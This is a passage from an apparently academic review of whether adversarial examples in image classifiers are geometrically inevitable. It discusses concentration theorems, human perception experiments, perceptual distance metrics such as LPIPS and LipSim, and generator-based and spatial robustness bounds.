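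A classifier that copied a person exactly would satisfy the theorem without ever disagreeing with that person. Dai and Gifford therefore argue that a vision system aligned with human vision "ought not be robust to small perturbations". More precisely, it should ignore the small changes that people ignore and respond to those that change how people label the image.

Line drawings explain the l2 bound less well. Changing 633 values from black to white produces a change with an l2 length of about 25, four times the 6.3 that the theorem allows. Dai and Gifford acknowledge this and leave open which visible patterns are small enough to meet this bound.

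The bigger limitation is that the theorem counts all labelled images equally. Most of them are presumably close to static, with a barely visible shape that changing a few hundred pixels could well erase. The same number of changes seems unlikely to make a clear photograph of a dog unrecognisable. Each photograph also has an enormous number of grainy versions that people would still label, so photographs are a tiny share of the labelled images. The theorem could therefore hold even if every photograph ever taken belonged to the safe 1%.

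### Human vision as a counterexample

A natural objection to inevitability is that human vision is already a robust classifier. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* describes people as having very good, though imperfect, accuracy under l2 attacks on natural images, which appears to conflict with the impossibility results. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that if the brain could resist a class of adversarial examples, this would prove that a mechanism for resisting them exists.

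*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that people cope better than networks with photographs covered by semi-transparent geometric masks. Human accuracy fell gradually as the masks became more opaque, while network accuracy fell steeply. At the highest opacity, even the best networks misclassified about 13% of the images that people recognised. But nobody had designed the masks to fool people, so the test measures something weaker than resistance to an attack.

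People seem immune to adversarial examples partly because of how the term is defined. Elsayed and colleagues note that no adversarial example for a human could exist if adversarial examples had to be imperceptible, or if a mistake meant departing from the human answer. But people are exempt only from changes they cannot see, and the theorems don't guarantee that the changes are invisible.

People also have an advantage in tests, because no one can compute the gradient of a human brain to find the most damaging change to an image. Random tests can easily miss such changes, as they did with the concentric spheres.

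A stronger reply is that people's ordinary mistakes already imply that human vision has adversarial examples. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, cite Ford and colleagues for the claim that, in high dimensions, any classifier that makes some errors on noisy or naturally varying images must have adversarial examples.

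Suppose that someone adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every value of a 224-by-224 photograph, and that a person mislabels 1% of the noisy versions. Gaussian noise concentrates whether or not photographs do. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of the noisy versions lie within an l2 distance of 0.23 of one that the person mislabels, although the noise has an l2 norm of about 39.

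The calculation requires the mistakes to depend on the image. Someone who presses the wrong button once in a hundred trials also has an error rate of 1%, but those slips would not recur on the same images. If at least half of the noisy versions are 10 or more away from any image-dependent mistake, the rate of such mistakes must be below one in 10²⁰⁰⁰, which no experiment could distinguish from zero. We therefore can't infer from ordinary human error rates how close the nearest image-dependent mistake is.

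### Brief glimpses

Elsayed and colleagues dealt with the problem of definition by treating the answer a person gives with unlimited time as correct, and then testing people who had very little time. Their 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then a series of random patterns, and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

The researchers changed the pixels of some images by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, in a pattern designed to fool ten networks at once. They had given each network an extra first layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. As a control, they flipped the same pattern upside down before adding it to the image, which keeps the size of the change but removes almost all of its effect on networks.

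People made more mistakes with the original pattern than with the upside-down one. Veerabadran and colleagues put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. Their participant numbers match those of the 2018 study in every group, so they probably used the same data.

In another condition, neither label was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane, altered by up to 40 steps to look like a dog to the networks, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attack's target label more often than chance, which suggests that the pattern did more than degrade the image.

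With unlimited time, most people still name the altered objects correctly, but the alterations may still cause some errors. When 50 people did the cat-and-dog task without a time limit, they misclassified 13.5% of the altered images and 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues caution that changes of this size may simply hide important parts of the animal.

### Changes of two brightness steps

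Veerabadran and colleagues then tested changes of between 2 and 16 steps. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people compared two altered versions of the same picture for as long as they liked. In one experiment, for example, people saw two versions of a picture of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards a third category. They had to say which looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like the third category.

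In all three experiments, people chose the same version as the networks more often than chance, by about 3 to 7 percentage points. The omelette design makes it unlikely that they were simply picking the more distorted picture, because their choice from the same pair depended on the question. With changes of only 2 steps, people chose the expected version 52% of the time in this design. A network that was not used to make the images did so 85.3% of the time.

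This effect is real but tiny, and it is not a change of label. Even at 16 steps, people made relatively few errors when they classified single images. The looser reading of step 2 therefore holds, since the person still calls the picture an omelette. But two pictures that differ by no more than 2 steps per value can still affect people differently, so they are not strictly the same to a human.

The result also complicates the argument from diverging concepts, because people respond to some of the same patterns as networks, though they give those patterns far less weight.

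Earlier studies with more conspicuous images disagreed about this. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people could reliably predict the labels machines gave to adversarial images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found this agreement weak. They attributed it to educated guesses from features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When they controlled for such factors, agreement dropped to near chance.

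### Changes that move people to another category

The effects are much larger when researchers use an adversarially trained network to design the change. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to alter 224-by-224 photographs by an l2 distance of up to 30. Random noise of the same l2 size leaves people's answers stable. The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine kinds of animal.

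At a distance of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers tried to make people see a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Similar attacks succeeded 55% of the time on photographs from the internet and 70% of the time on pure noise. At the same distance, changes designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect, and blending in a photograph of the target animal had almost none either. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

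Nobody can show that the new labels are wrong, so these images don't count as adversarial examples for people. They do provide evidence that many real photographs, not only near-static images, lie fairly close in l2 to pictures that people put in another category. Dai and Gifford's theorem can't provide that evidence.

A distance of 30 is still almost five times the theorem's 6.3, and more than the 23.2 it took to replace a tennis ball with a strawberry. Gaziv and colleagues show that a search can find such pictures from a wide range of starting images, but they do not claim that every photograph has one nearby.

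They also compared people with a second network, trained the same way as the one used to design the changes. People typically needed a change about twice as large for the same disruption. This probably overstates human robustness, because the search was guided by the first network's weaknesses and could only find human weaknesses that the network shared.

### The advantage of not being the target

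In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) give some indication of how much it matters which system an attack targets. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two adversarially trained networks confidently labelled differently. Sixty people then chose between the networks' two labels.

On pictures that targeted them, the four networks agreed with individual people only 49% to 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. On pictures that targeted other networks, the same four agreed with people 65% to 72% of the time. Being the target therefore lowered a network's agreement with people by roughly 15 to 20 percentage points. No pictures targeted people, so their average agreement of 81% with one another may make human vision look better than it is.

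But targeting does not explain the whole difference. Another 17 robust networks, which had not been used to produce the pictures, agreed with people only 67% of the time on average. Reznik and colleagues mention Kriegeskorte's suggestion that individual people may have their own adversarial weaknesses, which remain hidden because targeting a single observer is so difficult.

*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes an attempt to do this. The researchers adapted networks to individual people's answers, then used the networks to design images meant to steer those people's choices. On natural images, adapting a network to one person improved its accuracy by only about 2 percent, so it probably still predicted that person's particular weaknesses only roughly.

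## Does the argument survive under computed perceptual distances?

An obvious repair is to replace lp with a distance designed to match human judgments of similarity. If every image within a short distance of a photograph looked the same to people, step 2 of the geometric reply would hold. But step 1 would need a new proof or new measurements, because photographs may concentrate more or less under the new distance than under lp.

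### How the distances work

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images patch by patch and averages the results. For two patches with mean brightness μ₁ and μ₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and covariance σ₁₂, the score is

(2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂))

Identical patches score 1. The constants c₁ and c₂, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1, keep the formula stable in dark or smooth patches. Unlike a norm, SSIM depends on the picture as well as the change. Noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 lowers the score to about 0.48 in a perfectly smooth patch of sky, but only to about 0.99 in grass whose brightness already varies by 0.2. The altered photograph of the ox showed the same pattern.

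Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity. It compares the internal activations of a network that somebody trained for another task, usually recognising objects:

1. Give both images to the network and record its activations at several layers. At each position in the picture, a layer produces a list of numbers, one per feature.
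2. Scale each list to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each difference by a weight for that feature, and add up the squares.
4. Average over the positions in each layer, then add up the layers.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights (1,472 of them for a network called VGG) to choices that people had made between distorted patches.

DreamSim, a newer distance, joins the outputs of three large networks into one list of numbers per image and takes 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023, *LipSim*). Its designers then adjusted it to match human choices in the NIGHT data set. DISTS, another learned distance, combines comparisons of structure and texture.

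Wasserstein distance compares two images with the same total brightness. It is the least effort needed to turn one image into the other by moving brightness between pixels, where the effort of each move is the amount of brightness times the distance it moves.

LPIPS and DreamSim, as originally defined, can violate the triangle inequality, which stage 2 of the general theorem requires. For example, if three images have DreamSim lists at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance from each image to the next is 0.29, but the distance from the first to the third is 1, which is more than the sum of the two steps. The square root of either distance satisfies the inequality. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses the square root of LPIPS, with all weights set to 1.

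### How well they match people

Zhang and colleagues showed people a small patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. The distortions included blur, noise, compression, shifts and the output of image-processing networks. People often disagreed, so no distance measure could agree with every answer.

| Distance | Average agreement with human choices |
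|---|---|
| SSIM | 63.1% |
| l2 | 63.2% |
| Activations of VGG | 67.0% |
| Activations of SqueezeNet | 68.6% |
| Activations of AlexNet | 68.9% |
| Another person | 73.9% |

Guessing would score 50%. Measured above that baseline, l2 achieves a little over half of the agreement that people reach with one another, and AlexNet about four-fifths. SSIM does no better than l2, partly because its designers did not intend it for images with shifts and warps. The network scores in the table use no fitted weights. Fitting weights added at most 1.5 percentage points on the output of real image-processing programs, and retraining the whole network on human choices lowered the score on that output.

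DreamSim matches 96.2% of human choices on NIGHT, but this is a different test from the one Zhang and colleagues used for LPIPS, so the figure does not show how far DreamSim is ahead of LPIPS. Zhang and colleagues did not test Wasserstein distance.

LPIPS can err in either direction. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) used it in place of human judges to compare images that a network represents in the same way. LPIPS and people ranked the networks similarly, but one network scored 39% with human judges and 4% with LPIPS. *A Loss Function for Generative Neural Networks Based on Watson's Perceptual Model* (2020) found that distances based on deep networks match content well but underestimate how much people notice graphical artifacts. The paper attributes this to the networks' training, because ignoring distortions helps them recognise objects.

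### Does vulnerability carry over from l2?

By the transfer rule, if a distance never exceeds L times the l2 distance, a guarantee at an l2 distance of ε also holds at L × ε in that other distance. Little carries over for photographs, because the l2 theorems guarantee nothing about them at short distances. The fairest test is therefore the artificial case in which a class is spread evenly over the cube of all possible images, where the 99% guarantee starts at an l2 distance of 0.93.

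In that case the guarantee carries over to SSIM, because almost every image in the cube looks like static, and a change of that length lowers SSIM in static by less than 0.01. The same change can lower SSIM much more in smooth or dark pictures, which include many photographs.

Wasserstein distance is at the other extreme. In a 32-by-32 grey image, moving a dot that is 0.7 brighter than its surroundings one pixel sideways is a change of about 1 in l2 distance and 0.7 in Wasserstein distance. Brightening the left half of the image by about 8 of the 255 brightness steps and darkening the right half by as much is also a change of about 1 in l2, but the Wasserstein distance is 256, because brightness has to move halfway across the image. L is therefore at least 256, so the l2 guarantee at 0.93 becomes a Wasserstein guarantee at about 240 or more.

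A better proof could not lower that figure much, as a simple classifier shows. It multiplies each pixel's value by its horizontal distance from the centre (negative on the left), adds up the results and reports whether the total is positive. Moving one unit of brightness by one pixel changes the total by at most 1, so changing the label requires a Wasserstein distance of at least the total's absolute value. For random static the total has a standard deviation of about 85, and 99% of images become vulnerable only at a distance of about 220. Two images of static are a similar distance apart. Even images spread evenly over the cube therefore do not concentrate at short Wasserstein distances.

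(Despite its concern for position, this distance is still a norm of the difference between the two images. The same change costs the same in a clear sky and in grass.)

Ghazanfari and colleagues searched for changes of l2 length 1 that moved 500 photographs as far as possible in DreamSim distance. The average distance between a photograph and its altered copy reached about 0.6, so L for DreamSim is at least about 0.6. Pictures of quite different things can be that far apart. The guarantee at an l2 distance of 0.93 therefore becomes one at a DreamSim distance of about 0.56 or more, which is too large to ensure an unnoticeable change.

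No useful L is known for LPIPS. Step 2 of its calculation makes the worst case hard to bound, because scaling a list of numbers that are all close to zero magnifies any small change in them.

A failed transfer does not refute the theorems, since photographs could still concentrate under one of these distances for reasons of their own.

### Nobody seems to have measured it

No direct measurement of concentration under a perceptual distance appears to have been published. Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated concentration for l-infinity and l2. Prescott and colleagues defined it for any distance but estimated it only for lp distances. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* mentions several studies that replace the unknown distribution of photographs with a generative model. Such a model would supply unlimited sample images, but researchers would still have to choose the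 distance.

The measurement looks feasible for LPIPS. In Laidlaw and colleagues' version, the LPIPS distance between two images is the Euclidean distance between two long lists of scaled activations, so one could run the half-space search on those lists instead of on pixels. The error region would be all images for which a weighted sum of the activations, with squared weights adding up to 1, exceeds some threshold. A change of LPIPS size ε moves the sum by at most ε, so an image outside the error region can reach it only if its sum is within ε of the threshold. Counting the photographs in that range would give an upper bound on how much concentration there can be.

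The result of the count is not obvious either. Networks trained to recognise objects tend to separate the classes in their later layers, and the general theorem fails when classes are far enough apart. Concentration within each class could still support the geometric reply, but nobody knows how tightly photographs of cats, for example, cluster in these activations.

### Attacks within an LPIPS ball

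Laidlaw and colleagues instead attacked real networks while limiting the altered image's LPIPS distance from the original, as measured with AlexNet. Their first attack, PPGD, repeatedly takes the small step of a given LPIPS length that most increases the classifier's error, and pulls the image back when it exceeds the distance limit. Their second, LPA, maximises the classifier's error minus a penalty for exceeding the limit, and increases the penalty if the resulting image is too far from the original.

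The study also tested how visible the changes were. People saw two images for one second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between, and said whether the images were the same. The study collected 14,000 answers on seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. When the two images were identical, people called them different 4% of the time.

| Attack on 100 ImageNet classes | Pairs that people called different | Success against a network trained to resist that attack |
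|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 11% | 44% |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 39% | 56% |
| PPGD, LPIPS 0.5 | 9% | 69% |
| LPA, LPIPS 0.5 | 27% | 98% |
| PPGD, LPIPS 1 | 25% | 92% |
| LPA, LPIPS 1 | 45% | 100% |

Across the attacks, average LPIPS distance and visibility had a correlation of 0.94, so LPIPS is a good guide to how visible a type of attack is on average. It is a weaker guide to how visible the changes within a particular LPIPS ball are. PPGD and LPA had the same limit of 0.5, but people noticed LPA's changes three times as often. The brief display also probably makes the changes look subtler than they are. Redgrave and Czajka's participants spotted more than 80% of the changes at 8/255, compared with 39% in this study.

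Laidlaw and colleagues then trained networks on images generated by a faster version of LPA, a method they call perceptual adversarial training. They measured LPIPS with either AlexNet or the network being trained. On CIFAR-10 they also ran four attacks that do not use LPIPS: l-infinity, l2, slight warping and recolouring. The third column gives the share of images on which a network withstood all four.

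| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | All four other attacks | LPA, LPIPS 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, l-infinity | 86.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, l2 | 85.0% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Perceptual, own activations | 82.4% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Perceptual training is a real advance as a defence. Networks trained this way resisted the four attacks better than networks trained against one of them, even though they had not been trained on any of the four. On the ImageNet classes, the best perceptually trained network classified 32.5% of images correctly under all of five such attacks, compared with 12.3% for l2 training. But LPA reduced the accuracy of the best network there to 2.4%.

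The results in the last column are for particular networks, so they don't show that the inevitability argument survives. The geometric reply needs a result that holds for every classifier. Under l-infinity, even the best trained networks fail on CIFAR-10 images far more often than geometry requires. Without the missing measurement, nobody can tell whether the 90% failure rate under LPIPS is close to a minimum set by geometry or far above one.

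Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, later repeated LPA with a hardened version of LPIPS as the distance and the same limit of 0.5. The accuracy of two perceptually trained CIFAR-10 networks fell to 0.0% and 0.2%. The researchers describe the changes in their example pictures as invisible. However, the hardened distance gives the same pixel changes lower values than LPIPS does, so a limit of 0.5 may allow larger changes.

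A low score on a learned distance doesn't by itself show that people would miss the change. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) study attacks that limit the sum of all pixel changes, which tend to make a few large changes. When they also capped each change at 4/255, one attack's success rate on ImageNet photographs fell only from 89% to 85%, while its median LPIPS and DISTS distances fell by 68% and 62%. They conclude that the measured distortion is lower but do not claim "human imperceptibility", because neither distance comes with a threshold below which people see nothing. *R-LPIPS* treats an LPIPS of 0.5 as such a threshold and cites Laidlaw and colleagues for it, yet people in the Laidlaw study noticed 27% of the changes made by the LPA attack within that limit.

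### When the ruler can be fooled

Learned distances are computed by neural networks, so an attacker can fool them in much the same way as a classifier. If a visible change gets a small distance, the ball around an image contains images that look different to people, and step 2 fails. An invisible change can also get a large distance. The ball then leaves out images that belong in it, and photographs may seem less concentrated than they would under a distance that matched human perception.

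Most of the evidence concerns the second error. In *R-LPIPS*, changes of up to 0.05 per pixel value pushed nearly all of the tested photographs above an LPIPS of 0.5. *R-LPIPS* classes this as a failure of LPIPS because it describes such changes as nearly imperceptible. That description is doubtful, since 0.05 is almost 13 brightness steps and people in Laidlaw and colleagues' study noticed 39% of changes of 8 steps.

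In a cleaner demonstration, *LipSim* (Ghazanfari and colleagues) altered only the reference image in each NIGHT question, leaving the two candidates unchanged. A change of l2 length 0.5 cut DreamSim's agreement with people from 96.2% to 46.3%, which is below chance, and a change of length 2 cut it to 0.9%. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image, a change of length 0.5 shifts each pixel value by about a third of one brightness step. Such a small shift could not plausibly reverse a person's judgment of similarity.

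Researchers have tried to harden these distances in several ways:

- *Adversarial training.* *R-LPIPS* retrains LPIPS on attacked patches. For patches distorted by neural networks, agreement with people was 83% for both versions before an attack. When the attack altered one of the two candidates by up to 8/255, it fell to 68% for ordinary LPIPS and 75% for the hardened version.
- *Robust features.* *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) starts from CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, and fine-tunes it against attacks. The resulting distance beats existing ones without any training on human choices, and matches the best of them after such training while staying robust. Small changes could completely defeat a filter for explicit images that relied on an ordinary learned distance, but not one that used the robust distance.
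- *Proof.* LipSim imitates DreamSim with a network built so that its output never moves further than its input does in l2. A change of l2 length δ therefore alters the distance to any other image by at most δ.

The proof lets Ghazanfari and colleagues certify individual answers. Suppose LipSim places one candidate closer to the reference image than the other by a margin M. Then no change to the reference image shorter than M divided by the distance between the candidates' outputs can reverse the choice. The version with the strongest certificates at a length of 0.14 agrees with people on 82.9% of unaltered questions. It provably keeps the right answer on 66.4% of questions for every change up to that length, and on 23.5% for every change up to 0.42. These lengths are very short. LipSim does better against actual attacks, agreeing with people on 72.2% of questions at a length of 2.

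All of these figures still depend on lp. To train or certify a robust perceptual distance, someone must first decide which changes it should ignore, and *R-LPIPS* and *LipSim* both use an lp ball for that. This is harmless at the sizes LipSim certifies, since nobody could see the changes, but it is less safe at 8/255. Some changes of that size alter what people see, and the distance is then trained to ignore them.

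Hardening a perceptual metric can also let the l2 theorems carry over to it. They don't carry over to DreamSim, largely because it is fragile, but they do carry over to LipSim. LipSim's outputs all have length 1, so a change of l2 size δ produces a LipSim distance of at most δ²/2, and an adversarial example guaranteed within l2 distance 0.93 is also within LipSim distance 0.43. Whether 0.43 is small depends on how far apart LipSim places ordinary pictures. This result applies to a class that fills the cube evenly. For photographs, the l2 theorem guarantees almost nothing, so a metric that resists small pixel changes adds little.

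## Does the argument survive when the changes are semantic?

A semantic perturbation changes a meaningful property of an image, such as an animal's pose or the colour of the light. The change in pixels can be large, so theorems about lp balls don't cover it. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the geometric argument to such changes by studying images from a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images.

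### A theorem for generated images

The generator starts from a latent vector, a list of d numbers drawn independently from a standard bell curve. A smooth generator turns nearby vectors into similar images. The theorem expresses this smoothness as a function ω. A step of length t in the latent space changes the image by at most ω(t), in whichever norm is chosen to measure the change. In the simplest case, ω(t) is L × t for some constant L.

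Fawzi and colleagues define two kinds of robustness for a generated image:

- *In-distribution robustness* is the distance to the nearest image that the generator can produce and that the classifier labels differently.
- *Unconstrained robustness* is the distance to the nearest differently labelled image of any kind. It can't be greater than the in-distribution robustness.

The proof works like the one for the sphere, with latent vectors in place of the inputs. If the classifier labels a share p of the generated images "cat", the latent vectors of all other images have total probability Φ(a), where a = Φ⁻¹(1 − p). Expanding this set by t adds at least Φ(a + t) − Φ(a), and each added vector produces an image labeled "cat" but lies within t of a vector whose image has another label. Summing these gains over all labels gives a lower bound on the share of images within a latent distance t of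 another label. A latent step of t changes the image by at most ω(t), so all these images have an in-distribution robustness of at most ω(t).

If no label covers more than half of the images, this total is at least 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−t²/2), which is 83% when t is 2. With ten equally common labels, half of all images are within a latent distance of 0.36 of another label. These figures don't depend on the number of latent dimensions, d, but two random latent vectors are about √(2d) apart. That distance is 14 when d is 100, so 0.36 is small by comparison.

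This is the strongest case that the inevitability argument survives. The cube theorem gave no guarantee for photographs because they occupy so little of the cube. Here the guarantee can hold even if the images lie on an extremely thin surface, because the concentration occurs among the latent vectors, which follow a bell curve by design. The generator also produces the altered image, which is therefore a plausible natural picture if the generator is good. Fawzi and colleagues point out that latent vectors break images down into meaningful factors, such as lighting and the features of objects, so a short latent step should be a small semantic change.

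The generators had 100 latent dimensions and were trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The table shows the distance needed to change the label of a quarter of the images, as a share of the average norm of a latent vector or an image. The limit is an upper bound on this distance for any classifier.

| Kind of robustness | SVHN: limit | SVHN: best network | CIFAR-10: limit | CIFAR-10: best network |
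|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent space | 0.016 | 0.0066 | 0.016 | 0.0036 |
| In-distribution | 0.36 | 0.033 | 0.10 | 0.0083 |
| Unconstrained | 0.36 | 0.014 | 0.10 | 0.0020 |

The best SVHN network is within a factor of 2.5 of the limit in the latent space, so geometry accounts for much of its fragility there. In pixels, the best networks fall short by a factor of 11 to 50. The pixel limits are also less certain and may be too low, because the researchers estimated ω by searching for the largest change that a latent step can cause, and a search can miss the largest one.

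A tenth of a typical CIFAR-10 image's l2 norm is roughly 1.4 to 3, depending on whether a pixel value of zero means mid-grey or black. The usual l-infinity ball extends to an l2 distance of 1.7, so this guarantee, unlike the cube theorem's, is somewhat relevant at the distances experimenters use.

The theorem doesn't explain why networks are so much less robust to unconstrained changes than to in-distribution ones. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an in-distribution robustness of 0.0059 and an unconstrained robustness of 0.0002, about thirty times less. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the gap need never exceed a factor of two. Their proof turns any classifier into a new one that replaces its input with the nearest image the generator can produce and then applies the old classifier. If a generated image is moved by a distance s, the nearest generated image to the result is at most s away from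 it, and so at most 2s from the original. The new classifier's label can therefore change only if 2s is at least the old classifier's in-distribution robustness.

### People's labels change within the same distance

Like the theorems of Shafahi and colleagues, this one applies to human labels. If people sorted these images into ten equally common classes, half of the images would be within a latent distance of 0.36 of an image in another class. A smooth generator that can produce both frogs and trucks must also produce images on the border between the two, and in high dimensions most images are close to some border.

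The argument still depends on the assumption that distance tracks similarity as humans judge it, but the distance is now measured in the latent space instead of between pixels. The assumption fails there at the radius the theorem requires, just as it did for lp balls.

The latent version of the theorem doesn't require the generator to be smooth, so the result can't depend on how similar the images from neighbouring latent points look. Fawzi and colleagues present the lack of a smoothness requirement as an advantage. But if someone cuts the range of one latent number into slices of equal probability and shuffles them, the scrambled generator produces the same images with the same probabilities as before. The theorem then gives the same guarantee, although a tiny latent step may now replace a frog with a truck. With a smooth generator, neighbouring images are similar, but ω measures their similarity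 with a norm on pixels.

They also give a geometric explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the generated images, and no label is too common, then for at least 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−t²/2) − 2δ of the images, some single change within ω(t) alters both classifiers' answers. This somewhat weakens transfer as evidence that networks' concepts diverge from people's. But the result also applies when one of the classifiers is a person. If a network and a person disagree on 1% of the images, then for at least 81% of them, some change within ω(2) alters both the network's answer and the person's, so the changed image is not an adversarial example.

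Fawzi and colleagues note that their theorem bounds the norm of a change, "not the human perceptibility". They conclude that if human vision is robust to small changes, no smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space can describe natural images. They mention generators that use a different function for each class as one way to avoid this conclusion.

### One generator for each class

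Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, take this route. If one generator produces only goldfinches, every image it can reach is a goldfinch, at least if it works as intended. A short latent step then can't change the true label, and the theorem has to be about mistakes. If a classifier mislabels a share e of a class, the share of that class within an l2 distance ε of a mistake is at least about

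Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) + ε/L)

Here L is the greatest change in the image per unit of latent distance. For ten ImageNet classes, Zhang and colleagues estimated values of L mostly between 10 and 15, using images from the generator BigGAN shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. For goldfinches L was 11.7, so a change of length 2 in the image corresponds to a latent step of only 0.17. A classifier that mislabels 15% of goldfinches must then be vulnerable on about 19%, which is only slightly more.

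An upper limit on robustness was computed for each data set and compared with the measured robustness of adversarially trained networks. The networks had also learned from generated images, so the comparison is fair.

| Generated images and l2 distance | Upper limit on robustness | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Digits, 2 | 97.8% | 83.5% |
| Digits, 3 | 97.2% | 58.9% |
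| Ten ImageNet classes, 1 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, 2 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, 3 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

The limits assume an error rate of at least 1.5% for the digits and 15% for the ImageNet classes. The estimates of L are probably too low because they come from random neighbours rather than a search for the worst one. A larger L would raise the limits and widen the gap.

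The upper limit of 81.8% may be higher than any classifier can achieve. Zhang and colleagues also attacked the networks using only images that the generators could produce. The networks were much more robust to these attacks, and on the ImageNet classes they came fairly close to the limit. This suggests that a classifier could come about as close when all changes are allowed, because one can construct a classifier that copies a network's mistakes on generated images and classifies everything else correctly. Its robustness to all changes equals the network's in-distribution robustness. However, finding mistakes this way is a difficult search problem, so the attacks may have missed some, which would make the networks look more robust than they are.

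Zhang and colleagues conclude that the inevitability results do not apply to real image distributions. This conclusion is a little strong, since their experiment used generated pictures, but it agrees with the half-space estimates for real CIFAR-10 photographs.

The argument could still hold within a class if latent distance, rather than l2 distance, were the right measure of semantic change. When a classifier mislabels 1% of goldfinches, a latent step of 4.65 is enough to get from 99% of them to a mistake. BigGAN has 120 latent dimensions, so this step is about 30% of the distance between two random goldfinches, and a person would probably notice it. With 10,000 dimensions, the same step would be about 3% of that distance. Whether people would overlook such a step depends on the generator, so a theorem about Gaussian distributions can't establish it.

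### Changes with three degrees of freedom

Some semantic changes leave an attacker few choices. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height. Each change has only three parameters, the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts, so they could try a grid of 775 combinations on each image without the gradient methods that lp attacks use.

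| Accuracy of networks with standard training | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of 10 random changes | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

These networks are old, but the result still bears on the geometric reply because concentration of measure can't explain it. Suppose two images count as close only if one is a rotated and shifted version of the other. If a classifier gives every version of a picture the same label, then when it gets one version wrong it gets them all wrong, and an attacker gains nothing by switching between them. Its adversarial risk therefore equals its ordinary error rate, which is the lowest that risk can be. The images still have thousands of dimensions, but the attacker can vary only the rotation, the horizontal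 shift and the vertical shift, and a theorem that guarantees a mistake in some direction doesn't guarantee one that these changes can reach.

(This assumes that no part of the object leaves the picture. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the experiment with a black border wide enough to prevent that, and accuracy on the grid was still only 6.6% for CIFAR-10 and 15.4% for ImageNet.)

The failures must therefore come from what the networks learned, as in the argument from diverging concepts. The large gains from better training fit this explanation. Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on the worst of ten random versions of each image and, at test time, took a vote over their predictions for several versions. This raised accuracy on the grid to 98% for digits, 82% for CIFAR-10 and 56% for ImageNet, but adversarial training within an l-infinity ball left the CIFAR-10 network at 6.0% and reduced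 the digit network to 1.2%.

A 30-degree rotation is visible, so these attacks rely on the looser reading of step 2, that a person would still give the image the same label. This seems true of most photographs, though Engstrom and colleagues assume it without testing it on people.

### How newer models cope

Later networks handle small shifts better but not perfectly. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated a slight turn of the camera, which removes a thin strip of the scene from one side of the frame and adds a new strip on the other. They kept only images in which the object stayed fully visible. A one-pixel shift changed the predicted label for 6.5% of images with DINOv2, a large network trained without labels, and for 14.6% with OpenCLIP, which learned from captioned images. At nine pixels, the figures were 15.8% and 34.7%.

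Shifman and Weiss also built a defence, which shows directly that such failures are avoidable. It scores every possible crop of the picture with a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. After a small shift, almost all the same crops are still available, so the same one usually scores highest and the network receives the same pixels. The defence cut DINOv2's one-pixel failures to 1.3%, but accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%. For circular shifts, where pixels that leave one side reappear on the other, no crop is lost, and they report complete robustness without any retraining.

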